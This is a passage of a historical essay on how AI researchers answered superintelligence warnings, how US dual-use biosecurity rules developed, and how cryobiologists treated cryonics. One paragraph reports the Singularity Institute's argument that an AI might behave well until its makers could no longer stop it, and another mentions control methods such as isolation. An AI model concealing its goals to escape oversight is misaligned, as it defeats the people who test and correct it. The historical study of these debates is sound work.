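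Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he objected to giving computers certain jobs, including psychotherapy, however well they might perform. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his rule that people should not give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knew how to make computers wise. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, reviewed the book harshly. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy had accused him of saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, when he had written that he saw no way to set a limit on their intelligence. He also complained that McCarthy had attributed the book to "new left" politics and a struggle over jobs at MIT.

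From the 1960s to the 1980s, AI researchers got into trouble for promising too much. In 1966 an expert committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the US National Research Council ended its support after spending about $20 million. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British research council that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and the government stopped funding AI at most universities. The following year the US Defense Department's research agency cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues' "increasing exaggeration", saying they felt they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one. In the late 1980s the half-billion-dollar market for specialised AI computers collapsed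 within a year.

The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the funding cuts of the 1970s shrank the field. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. But the field's reputation suffered. John Markoff wrote in 2005 that at the low point some researchers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". To people with this history, a claim that machines would soon surpass humans sounded like the earlier promises that had led to the loss of their grants, whether the speaker was hopeful or afraid.

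### Machine ethics inside the field, catastrophic risk outside it

Machine ethics is research on building ethical rules or judgment into machines. It gained a place in the field in autumn 2005, when AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, hosted a symposium on it. The programme included papers on Asimov's laws of robotics and on a household robot guided by utilitarianism (AAAI, 2005). Articles in other respectable venues followed. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made the case for machine ethics in *Why Machine Ethics?*, published in a journal of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Anderson and Anderson (2007) did so in *Machine Ethics*, published in AAAI's own magazine, and asked AI researchers and ethicists to respect each other's expertise.

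Machine ethics suited AI researchers because they could write programs about it. One early prototype advised doctors on dilemmas such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. The symposium's organisers also presented the subject as a way to calm people's fears of autonomous machines.

Superhuman machines were a marginal subject even at the 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, submitted a paper on the ethics and politics of super-intelligent machines. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he reports that the organisers rejected it after poor reviewing, but offered him a poster and a short abstract. He knew of another rejected paper, by a well-known writer on AI ethics, that also discussed the practical consequences of intelligent machines, such as nearly universal unemployment.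 One accepted paper did discuss Bill Joy's warnings, but only to rebut them. This is a disappointed author's account, and symposiums reject papers for many reasons. His account also shows that the organisers did not ban the topic.

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, worked almost entirely on the risks from superhuman machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction but argued that an AI could destroy humanity through indifference, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, which humans also need. A machine with such a goal might behave well until its makers could no longer destroy it, so testing might fail to reveal the danger.

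They also identified the main uncertainty in Good's argument. A better AI is better at AI research, but the easiest improvements come first. Suppose that each generation of machine is 1.5 times as capable as the one before. After ten generations, capability has grown by a factor of

1.5^10 ≈ 58.

Now suppose instead that the first redesign adds 50 per cent of the original capability and each later redesign adds half as much as the previous one. The total gain can never exceed

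50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 100 per cent,

so the machines keep improving for ever but never become more than twice as capable as the first. Good's argument does not settle which pattern is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected rapid growth, partly because there might by then be plenty of cheap hardware on which to run many copies of the software. They admitted that they could not have much confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades.

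Their proposed solution was "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that remain stable as it rewrites itself. They wrote that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, and that a machine able to foresee the effects of changing its own goals should likewise refuse harmful changes. The hard part was giving it the right goals to begin with. Most of this was argument by analogy, and a sceptical engineer could test little of it. The Institute published the paper itself, relied on its own annual conference and visiting fellows to attract researchers, and said it was too small to do all the necessary work. Its staff had spoken at a European conference on computing and philosophy, but they had no established place in mainstream AI.

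### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the president of AAAI, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) quotes him as saying that "sooner or later" the field would have to make some sort of statement, because the "technorati" and people worried about intelligent machines were growing louder. He thought their ideas had something in common with the Rapture, the belief that God will suddenly carry the faithful to heaven.

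The panel's broad terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, were to consider when AI might match or surpass human intelligence and to respond to concerns about losing control of it. The 25 members, including the co-chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell, were nearly all prominent AI researchers. They included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had co-written a 1994 paper calling for software that would obey a version of Asimov's rule against harming humans.

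The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but it included none of the idea's leading advocates, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kurzweil or Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of a technological "singularity". Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody from the machine ethics community attended the panel's meeting either.

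After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 panel members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, said they had chosen the site for its beauty and its association with the biologists' 1975 conference. They warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to modify genes and had stopped some of their own experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

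Three subgroups divided the work. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. David Waltz chaired another on ethics and law, whose members discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what happens when machines simulate feelings. The third, under Milind Tambe, was originally titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". In their interim report of August 2009, the co-chairs called it the subgroup on shorter-term challenges and did not estimate when any disruptive advance might come.

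Members of the panel worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to build malware that learned about its victims. Before anyone had evidence of such attacks, they recommended research on defences. The biologists of 1975, by contrast, had debated accidents and left deliberate misuse to others.

McAllester's subgroup considered outsiders' fear that people would build a machine they could not control. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on practical short-term problems. It also wanted the public to hear more about how AI could improve human life.

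The panel nevertheless recommended research relevant to the risk. Members agreed that it would be valuable to have methods for understanding and verifying the full range of a complex system's behaviour, so that fewer outcomes would be unexpected. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. The panel also recommended research on machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to people.

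### What evidence the panel gave

Horvitz and Selman gave almost no support for the low likelihood. They reported no probabilities, dates or poll of the members, and did not explain why self-improving machines would stall. They wrote that the field should share its "rationale" for feeling comfortable, but did not give one. They promised a final report, but AAAI's page for the panel still has only the interim report and the slides from a briefing.

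The advice to the public is also hard to reconcile with the advice to researchers. If the field still had to define an intelligence explosion before anyone could estimate its likelihood, the panel had no firm basis for telling the public it was unlikely. Experts may reasonably call something improbable before studying it closely, but they should present that judgment as an opinion.

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup responsible for the reassurance, did not fully believe it. In *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation in which McAllester predicted that people would first be able to converse easily with computers. An "AI chain reaction" would come later, in which a computer improved itself and then repeated the process. McAllester thought that machines would certainly outthink humans eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. Fortnow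 disagreed, saying he believed that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. McAllester later told a correspondent that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he personally would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades and was trying his hardest to bring one about.

The panel is a weaker case of disowning a speculative risk than the removal of molecular manufacturing from the nanotechnology Act. Its members considered the warnings and did not use the same speculation to promote their own work. They were as sceptical of Kurzweil's utopia as of catastrophe, and the benefits they promised in medicine, transport and education did not depend on superhuman machines. But they reassured the public without an argument, and Horvitz's comments show that public perception of the field was one reason for convening them. No statement from the panel connects the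 reassurance to research grants.

Selman gave a franker account in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel. He recalls a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and adds that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist" and perhaps overhyped. Researchers who had lived through the field's cycles of hype understandably distrusted warnings from futurists.

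### From *Superintelligence* to the Luddite award

In 2014 Bostrom, who by then directed a research institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Much of the book examines ways of controlling one, such as isolating it from the world or giving it carefully chosen goals, and how each might fail. Bostrom did not claim that such a machine was near.

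The warnings became famous when Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates repeated them. Musk said that building AI was like "summoning the demon". In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) contrasted their fears with the limited abilities of real robots. He described the feared machines as self-aware and "out to do harm", but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that a machine needed neither self-awareness nor malice to be dangerous. The robots' limitations were also poor evidence about a danger that would come mainly from software.

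Several leading researchers replied that the danger was too distant to worry about. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought talk of evil machines distracted people from the jobs that automation would eliminate.

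Ng's comparison has some merit. Nobody can do much about crowding on Mars before anyone lives there, and a safety method designed for an unknown kind of AI may be useless for the kind people eventually build. But the comparison assumes there will be plenty of time between noticing the problem and suffering from it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, later offered a different comparison, in which people prepare to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes him as wanting the field to make such risks a central concern.

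The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the most open argument about money. It gave an annual "Luddite Award" to people it accused of holding back technology, and in January 2016 it chose "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, accepted that neither man was a Luddite. He complained that doomsday scenarios frightened politicians and the public, and so would probably erode support for AI research and adoption.

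Atkinson's argument is about the effects of a warning, and it would apply just as well to a true one. Smalley and the nanotechnology lobby had feared much the same effects. But Atkinson was not an AI researcher, so his words do not show why Ng or Brooks was sceptical. There was also little sign at the time of the loss of support he predicted. Selman's slides describe commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale "never seen before in our field".

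Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz and his wife had endowed as a successor to the 2009 AAAI panel, published an assessment in September 2016. Peter Stone chaired the 17 members of its first study group, five of whom, including Stone and Etzioni, had also served on the AAAI panel. The group considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own or was likely to do so soon.

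This improved on 2009 because readers could see the reason and the time limit. But a forecast that stops at 2030 doesn't address Bostrom's concern, which applied whenever superintelligence arrived. Newspaper readers could also easily mistake "not imminent" for a claim that the risk wasn't real.

### Two surveys that barely disagreed

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed expert opinion in four groups: participants at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI researchers. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

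Etzioni, who by then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought this sample unrepresentative. Some of the respondents had come from conferences devoted to human-level AI, and only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers had replied. In March 2016 AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a group the association elects for distinguished work. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied:

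| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two groups and wrote that for 92.5 per cent of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". One anonymous fellow attacked Bostrom rather than his argument, calling him a "professional scare monger".

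Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom, too, had written that the experts in his survey gave too little weight to late arrival dates. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of their respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

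Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's headline. A person who expects superintelligence in 40 years can still be very worried about it, and expecting it sooner doesn't imply worry. The answer "more than 25 years" also covers both 2042 and the year 3000. Even on timing, the two surveys hardly conflict. Someone who held the median views in Müller and Bostrom's survey would have given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 and expected superintelligence some time later, so they would probably have given Etzioni the same answer as most of the fellows.

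Etzioni's survey was still good evidence that few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence soon, and that a quarter thought it would never come. His criticism of the earlier sample was fair, although his own had a similar weakness. Depending on how the 113 fellows who did not reply would have answered, the share of all fellows expecting superintelligence within 25 years could have been anywhere from 3 to 62 per cent. The true figure was probably near the low end. Nobody can yet say whether the majority was right about the date, because the 25 years do not end until 2041.

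### What the sceptics had grounds to believe

In 2009 AI researchers had good reasons to think superhuman machines were not close. Selman recalls that robots could not really see or hear, and that Stanley, the self-driving car Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would give the machine a description of its surroundings. As late as 2014, Selman listed common sense among the important unknowns. He used Etzioni's example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where the reader must work out that "it" is the table. Language models were solving most puzzles of this kind within about six years.

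Selman also reports that a good fraction of AI researchers came to see progress as accelerating and human-level AI as approaching once machine perception began to work. That advance came largely from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data. The researchers' earlier doubts were probably sincere, because if they had merely been protecting the field, they would have had little reason to become more worried just as the money arrived.

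But the same change of mind shows how little the experts could foresee. Selman notes that researchers had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many had abandoned neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the 1980s. People who had missed a development only a few years away could not credibly reassure the public about an indefinite future. McAllester, whose view was not included in the panel's advice, was more accurate about his first milestone, since millions of people were conversing easily with computers by 2023.

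The sceptics eventually offered a technical argument against the intelligence explosion. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz wrote in Communications of the ACM in October 2015 that the idea conflicted with what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. If solving a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. Greater intelligence might meet such limits everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement could continue without limit, but it does not show that the limit is near human ability, since people face the same hard problems and get by with approximate answers. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that machines redesigning themselves might still make significant jumps in competence. They also acknowledged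 that nobody had yet done formal work to explore the possibility in depth, although members of the AAAI panel had asked for such work six years earlier.

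## How the question of misuse came back to biology

The biologists who left weapons out of the 1975 Asilomar conference expected a treaty to deal with them. For more than 25 years afterwards, the United States regulated genetic engineering mainly as a source of accidents. After someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, officials began asking scientists how other people might misuse their ordinary research.

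### What NIH's reviewers checked

Under the NIH guidelines, researchers described their planned experiments to a biosafety committee at their institution. The committee checked the containment and referred the most unusual cases to a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Reviewers could approve a well-contained experiment without asking who might later copy the published method.

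The guidelines bound only recipients of federal research money. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count companies' voluntary compliance as part of "a remarkable success story". But voluntary compliance only works with people who are willing to disclose their work, and the staff of a secret weapons programme had no reason to send NIH their plans.

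Biosafety and weapons work had once been much more closely linked. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* traces American biosafety meetings back to 1955, when military staff held classified sessions at Fort Detrick in Maryland, then the centre of the US biological weapons programme. Unclassified sessions began in 1957, and universities, hospitals and companies were taking part by 1966. The civilian biologists of the 1970s thus inherited some of their containment expertise from people who had needed it to develop weapons.

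### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Cobb reports that Richard Novick's working group asked the Asilomar conference to call for an international treaty expressly prohibiting engineered microbes for military purposes. When somebody asked in the final session what had happened to this request, David Baltimore said the organisers had deliberately left it out because the participants were split. Some had told him at length that it was a philosophical question about the right of free inquiry. Paul Berg proposed a vaguer sentence that did not mention weapons, stating that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and the conference accepted it.

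Diplomats soon gave the group most of what it had asked for. In 1980, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed at their first review conference that the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for years with a secret recombinant DNA programme called FERMENT. Western governments learned how large the Soviet effort was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

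American military interest was growing too. In *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*, the biologist George Wald complained that Defense Department funding for biological warfare research had risen fivefold between 1981 and 1987. The Convention allows defensive research, and Wald's figure does not show that the United States was making weapons. But he objected that governments often present weapons programmes as defensive to win public acceptance.

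### The anthrax letters and the Fink report

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The strain was natural and the NIH guidelines dealt with recombinant DNA, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented the attack.

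Congress responded within nine months. Laws passed in 2002 required any laboratory holding certain dangerous microbes or toxins to register with the government and adopt a security plan, according to the minutes of a new federal advisory board (NSABB, 2005). The laws covered both private and publicly funded laboratories, but they controlled only materials, so someone could still learn from a published paper how to make a microbe more dangerous.

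The geneticist Gerald Fink chaired a National Research Council committee on the misuse of biological research. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, popularised the phrase "dual-use dilemma" among biologists. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also be used to cause harm. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review for possible misuse, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread more easily. It proposed adding this review to the work of existing biosafety committees and left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. Editors of leading journals had already agreed in 2003 that they might occasionally have to change or reject a paper on security grounds.

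The Fink committee also asked for a national board of scientists and security experts, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. At its first meeting the following summer, NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, compared it with the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had adapted as the science changed. He hoped that guidelines for the new problem would evolve faster than efforts to misuse research. But the board could only advise, and most of the reviews the committee had proposed did not begin until the next crisis.

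### Synthetic biologists try to write their own rules

Synthetic biologists design and build living systems, often with DNA that companies make to order. They planned to vote on rules for their own field at a conference in Berkeley in May 2006. Stephen Maurer and colleagues at the University of California had prepared proposals on security. Under the most important one, researchers would refuse to buy DNA from companies that did not check orders for dangerous sequences. Supporters argued that a boycott could begin at once and affect suppliers in any country, whereas laws would take years and apply only in the country that passed them.

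Just before the conference, more than 30 civil society organisations published an open letter asking the scientists to withdraw their planned declaration. One organiser, ETC Group, had earlier called for a moratorium on nanotechnology. The signatories argued that people with careers and companies at stake should not write the rules for their own work, and that a voluntary code could delay proper regulation. They also objected that the scientists were concentrating on terrorism and neglecting effects on health, jobs and the environment. After Asilomar, critics had made almost the opposite complaint, that biologists had left out deliberate harm.

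The participants never held the vote. Instead, the organisers put a milder draft declaration online for comment. Some of the proposals survived. In 2009 several large suppliers formed a consortium to screen customers and orders, and the US government published voluntary guidance the following year. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, screening requirements for federally funded purchasers followed in April 2025. By 13 July 2027, under guidance that NIH issued in November 2026, those purchasers will have to use suppliers that follow the national screening policy. Both sides in 2006 had a point, because the researchers had identified a useful safeguard, but it took almost two decades to become compulsory even for customers with federal grants.

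### The conflict at SynBERC

Another experiment in self-governance began in 2006, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, led by the Berkeley engineer Jay Keasling. Social scientists worked inside the centre from the beginning. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and the political scientist Kenneth Oye led its Human Practices group, which was meant to work with the engineers while they were still choosing their research, instead of commenting on the consequences afterwards.

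In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett described what went wrong. In their account, the engineers were polite but indifferent. The centre rewarded them for building things and gave them little reason to change their plans after talking to an anthropologist. Rabinow wanted to study how the centre should prepare for misuse and other unexpected events, but he came to believe its leaders mainly expected his group to reassure the public and help the centre meet its funder's requirements.

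The centre's leaders denied neglecting security. They wanted advice that people in laboratories could use, and they thought Rabinow's group had produced too little of it. By 2011 Drew Endy, a bioengineer, had replaced him as head of Human Practices. Rabinow took this as evidence that the centre did not want serious scrutiny, while its managers saw it as a change of leadership in an underperforming programme.

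Oye stayed at SynBERC and continued to work on policy, including the risks of releasing engineered organisms, so the engineers did not simply expel social science. This makes it more likely that the two sides disagreed about what kind of help the social scientists should give. However, Rabinow's complaint about incentives does not depend on his version of the personal quarrel, since engineers could lose time by thinking about misuse and would rarely lose a grant if they didn't.

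### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it by 2011. That year two groups with NIH funding, under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to Science and Nature on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both groups worked in high-containment laboratories with official safety approval. Nobody had asked NSABB about misuse before the experiments, and it examined the papers only after they had been submitted.

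In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request because it had little power to do more. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government was supposed to classify federally funded basic research that needed to be secret and leave all other results unrestricted. The directive followed the 1982 National Academy of Sciences panel, which had distinguished university research from its military applications. That distinction protected universities from Cold War controls, but it left officials in 2011 with no established way to share a paper's details with only some scientists.

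In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise similar changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that surveillance was too slow and patchy for this to help much, and that the information could help someone cause a pandemic.

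A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication after a delay. At the end of March the board considered revised versions of both papers and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months. The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received one. The licence requirement gave the Dutch government a legal means of controlling the paper regardless of who had funded the work, though many scientists considered it censorship.

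While the board was meeting, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research, eight years after the Fink report and 11 years after the anthrax letters. Federal agencies now had to look for projects that used any of 15 listed microbes and toxins and might have one of seven dangerous effects, much like those on the Fink committee's list. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other research institutions similar duties.

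### From a pause in funding to a ban

Accidents caused the next change. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at an NIH site. In October the White House paused new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists had campaigned for restrictions mainly because they feared a modified virus might escape. Opponents of the pause warned that it would also stop useful work on vaccines and surveillance.

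NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing research that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. A departmental panel would weigh a project's risks and benefits before NIH funded it, but the panel reviewed only a handful of projects. Two years later NIH replaced the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which the Fink committee had wanted to involve in reviewing the risk of misuse. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, complained that hardly anyone outside American science had noticed the change.

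In May 2024 the White House combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules in one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. By then, arguments about whether the COVID-19 virus had come from a laboratory had made the subject intensely political.

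The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy covers any disease-causing microbe or toxin instead of a fixed list. It also covers creating mirror organisms, which are built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. A single new review body must check that projects that might fall under the ban do not. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

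In 2005 NSABB supported publishing a paper by government scientists and others who had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The new policy bars federal money for such work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports several criticisms. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, thought the wording so unclear that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy's purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society ASM said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect, prevent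 and treat illness.

The policy closes some of the gaps in the 1970s system. Institutions with federal funding must identify dangerous projects funded from other sources and report them every year. But stopping all privately funded work would take further legislation, and laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Journals should consider extra review, but the policy does not require it. Purely computational research, including the design of new organisms, remains allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Enforcement depends heavily on researchers' own declarations. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year, so a false one would have at least a 75 per cent chance of escaping a random audit that year.

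| Year | US measure | Main concern | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | NIH guidelines | Accidents with recombinant DNA | Recipients of NIH money |
| 2002 | Laws on dangerous microbes and toxins | Theft and misuse of materials | All laboratories holding them |
| 2012 | First dual-use policy | Misuse of research results | Federal agencies and the projects they funded |
| 2017 | Pandemic-pathogen framework | Accidents and misuse | Projects seeking funding from NIH's parent department |
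| 2026 | Ban on dangerous gain-of-function funding | Accidents and misuse | Recipients of federal life-science money |

In mid-November 2026, the projects NIH had identified were still on hold while researchers waited for its detailed instructions. The policy gives agencies two deadlines for this guidance, 120 days in one section and 180 in another, which fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. NIH was also considering comments on a replacement for the recombinant DNA guidelines. The replacement, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease, including the kind sent in the anthrax letters. It is still mainly about biosafety and would apply only to institutions that receive NIH money.

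### Did the omission in 1975 delay rules on misuse?

The case for blaming Asilomar starts with its organisers, who dropped the subject of misuse after Novick's group had raised it. The conference then helped establish a system that defined responsible biology as preventing accidents. Scientists trained under that system could follow every rule throughout their careers without considering how someone might use their results. The Fink committee thought biologists needed educating about misuse, and the H5N1 experiments went ahead with safety approval but no review by the biosecurity board. If NIH had put even one question about misuse on its forms in 1976, reviewers might have had decades of practice by 2011.

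But Baltimore had also excluded human genetic engineering, and the NIH committee took up that subject much sooner. *Watch on human experiments* (1984) reported that the committee had voted to review any proposal to put recombinant DNA into human subjects, largely because a presidential commission on bioethics had closed the year before. Exclusion from Asilomar was therefore not enough to keep a subject out of the NIH system for a generation. Researchers were preparing to try gene therapy on patients in the 1980s, so the committee had something specific to review. Weapons programmes, by contrast, were secret and seemed to be a matter for diplomats.

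The organisers rejected a request from Novick's group for a treaty, but accepting it would not have filled the gap either. By 1980 the Convention's members had agreed that they already had such a treaty. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes its lack of compliance measures. Countries spent much of the 1990s trying to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets. A stronger statement from 150 biologists in 1975 could hardly have overcome these objections.

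Cobb suggests that the molecular biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade President Richard Nixon to abandon America's biological weapons, would have improved the discussion at Asilomar. Cobb is probably right, but Soviet secrecy could mislead even an expert who had campaigned against such weapons for years. After an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Meselson found the official explanation of contaminated meat plausible. He changed his mind after leading an investigation there in the 1990s, which traced the outbreak to a military site.

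Britain is another comparison, though an imperfect one because British scientists had taken part in Asilomar. In 1976 its government set up an advisory group on genetic manipulation that included trade unionists and representatives of the public interest. This was closer to what Asilomar's critics wanted, but it too concentrated on laboratory safety. There was also less reason to worry about lone attackers then. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, notes that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do recombinant DNA research in 1975.

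The omission probably affected the form of the later rules more than their timing. Congress acted quickly once people had died, but officials then built most of the controls on research around the grant conditions and committees of local experts that NIH had used since 1976. Those tools suit an honest researcher who has overlooked a danger. They might have prompted an earlier argument about the H5N1 experiments, but they could not have stopped FERMENT and probably would not have stopped the person who mailed the anthrax.

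## Why some fields take up a speculative risk and others expel its advocates

A field's general attitude to danger cannot explain which warnings it takes up, because the biologists who spent years on laboratory accidents left biological weapons to be dealt with by a treaty. Cryobiologists, by comparison, shut out people whose ideas threatened nobody with catastrophe, while astronomers turned a once-ridiculed danger into a NASA programme. Some synthetic biologists abandoned one of their own long-term goals after concluding that it could be disastrous.

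### Cryobiologists against cryonics

Cryobiologists study living things at low temperatures and have learned to store sperm, embryos and blood cells. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. It began in the 1960s, when Robert Ettinger promoted it in *The Prospect of Immortality*. Cryonics involves a speculative benefit rather than a speculative risk, so it helps show whether scientists exclude outsiders even when there is no frightening scenario to suppress.

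Some cryobiologists were friendly to cryonics at first. In July 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of its sternest critics, advised a New York group by telephone on freezing its first client. Armand Karow accepted a grant from the same group and wrote a column for its newsletter. *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) reports that by early 1970 colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonicists' scientific advisory board to resign. Mike Darwin, a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the war's "generals", relied partly on anonymous informants. The letters and minutes he quotes are better evidence than his recollections.

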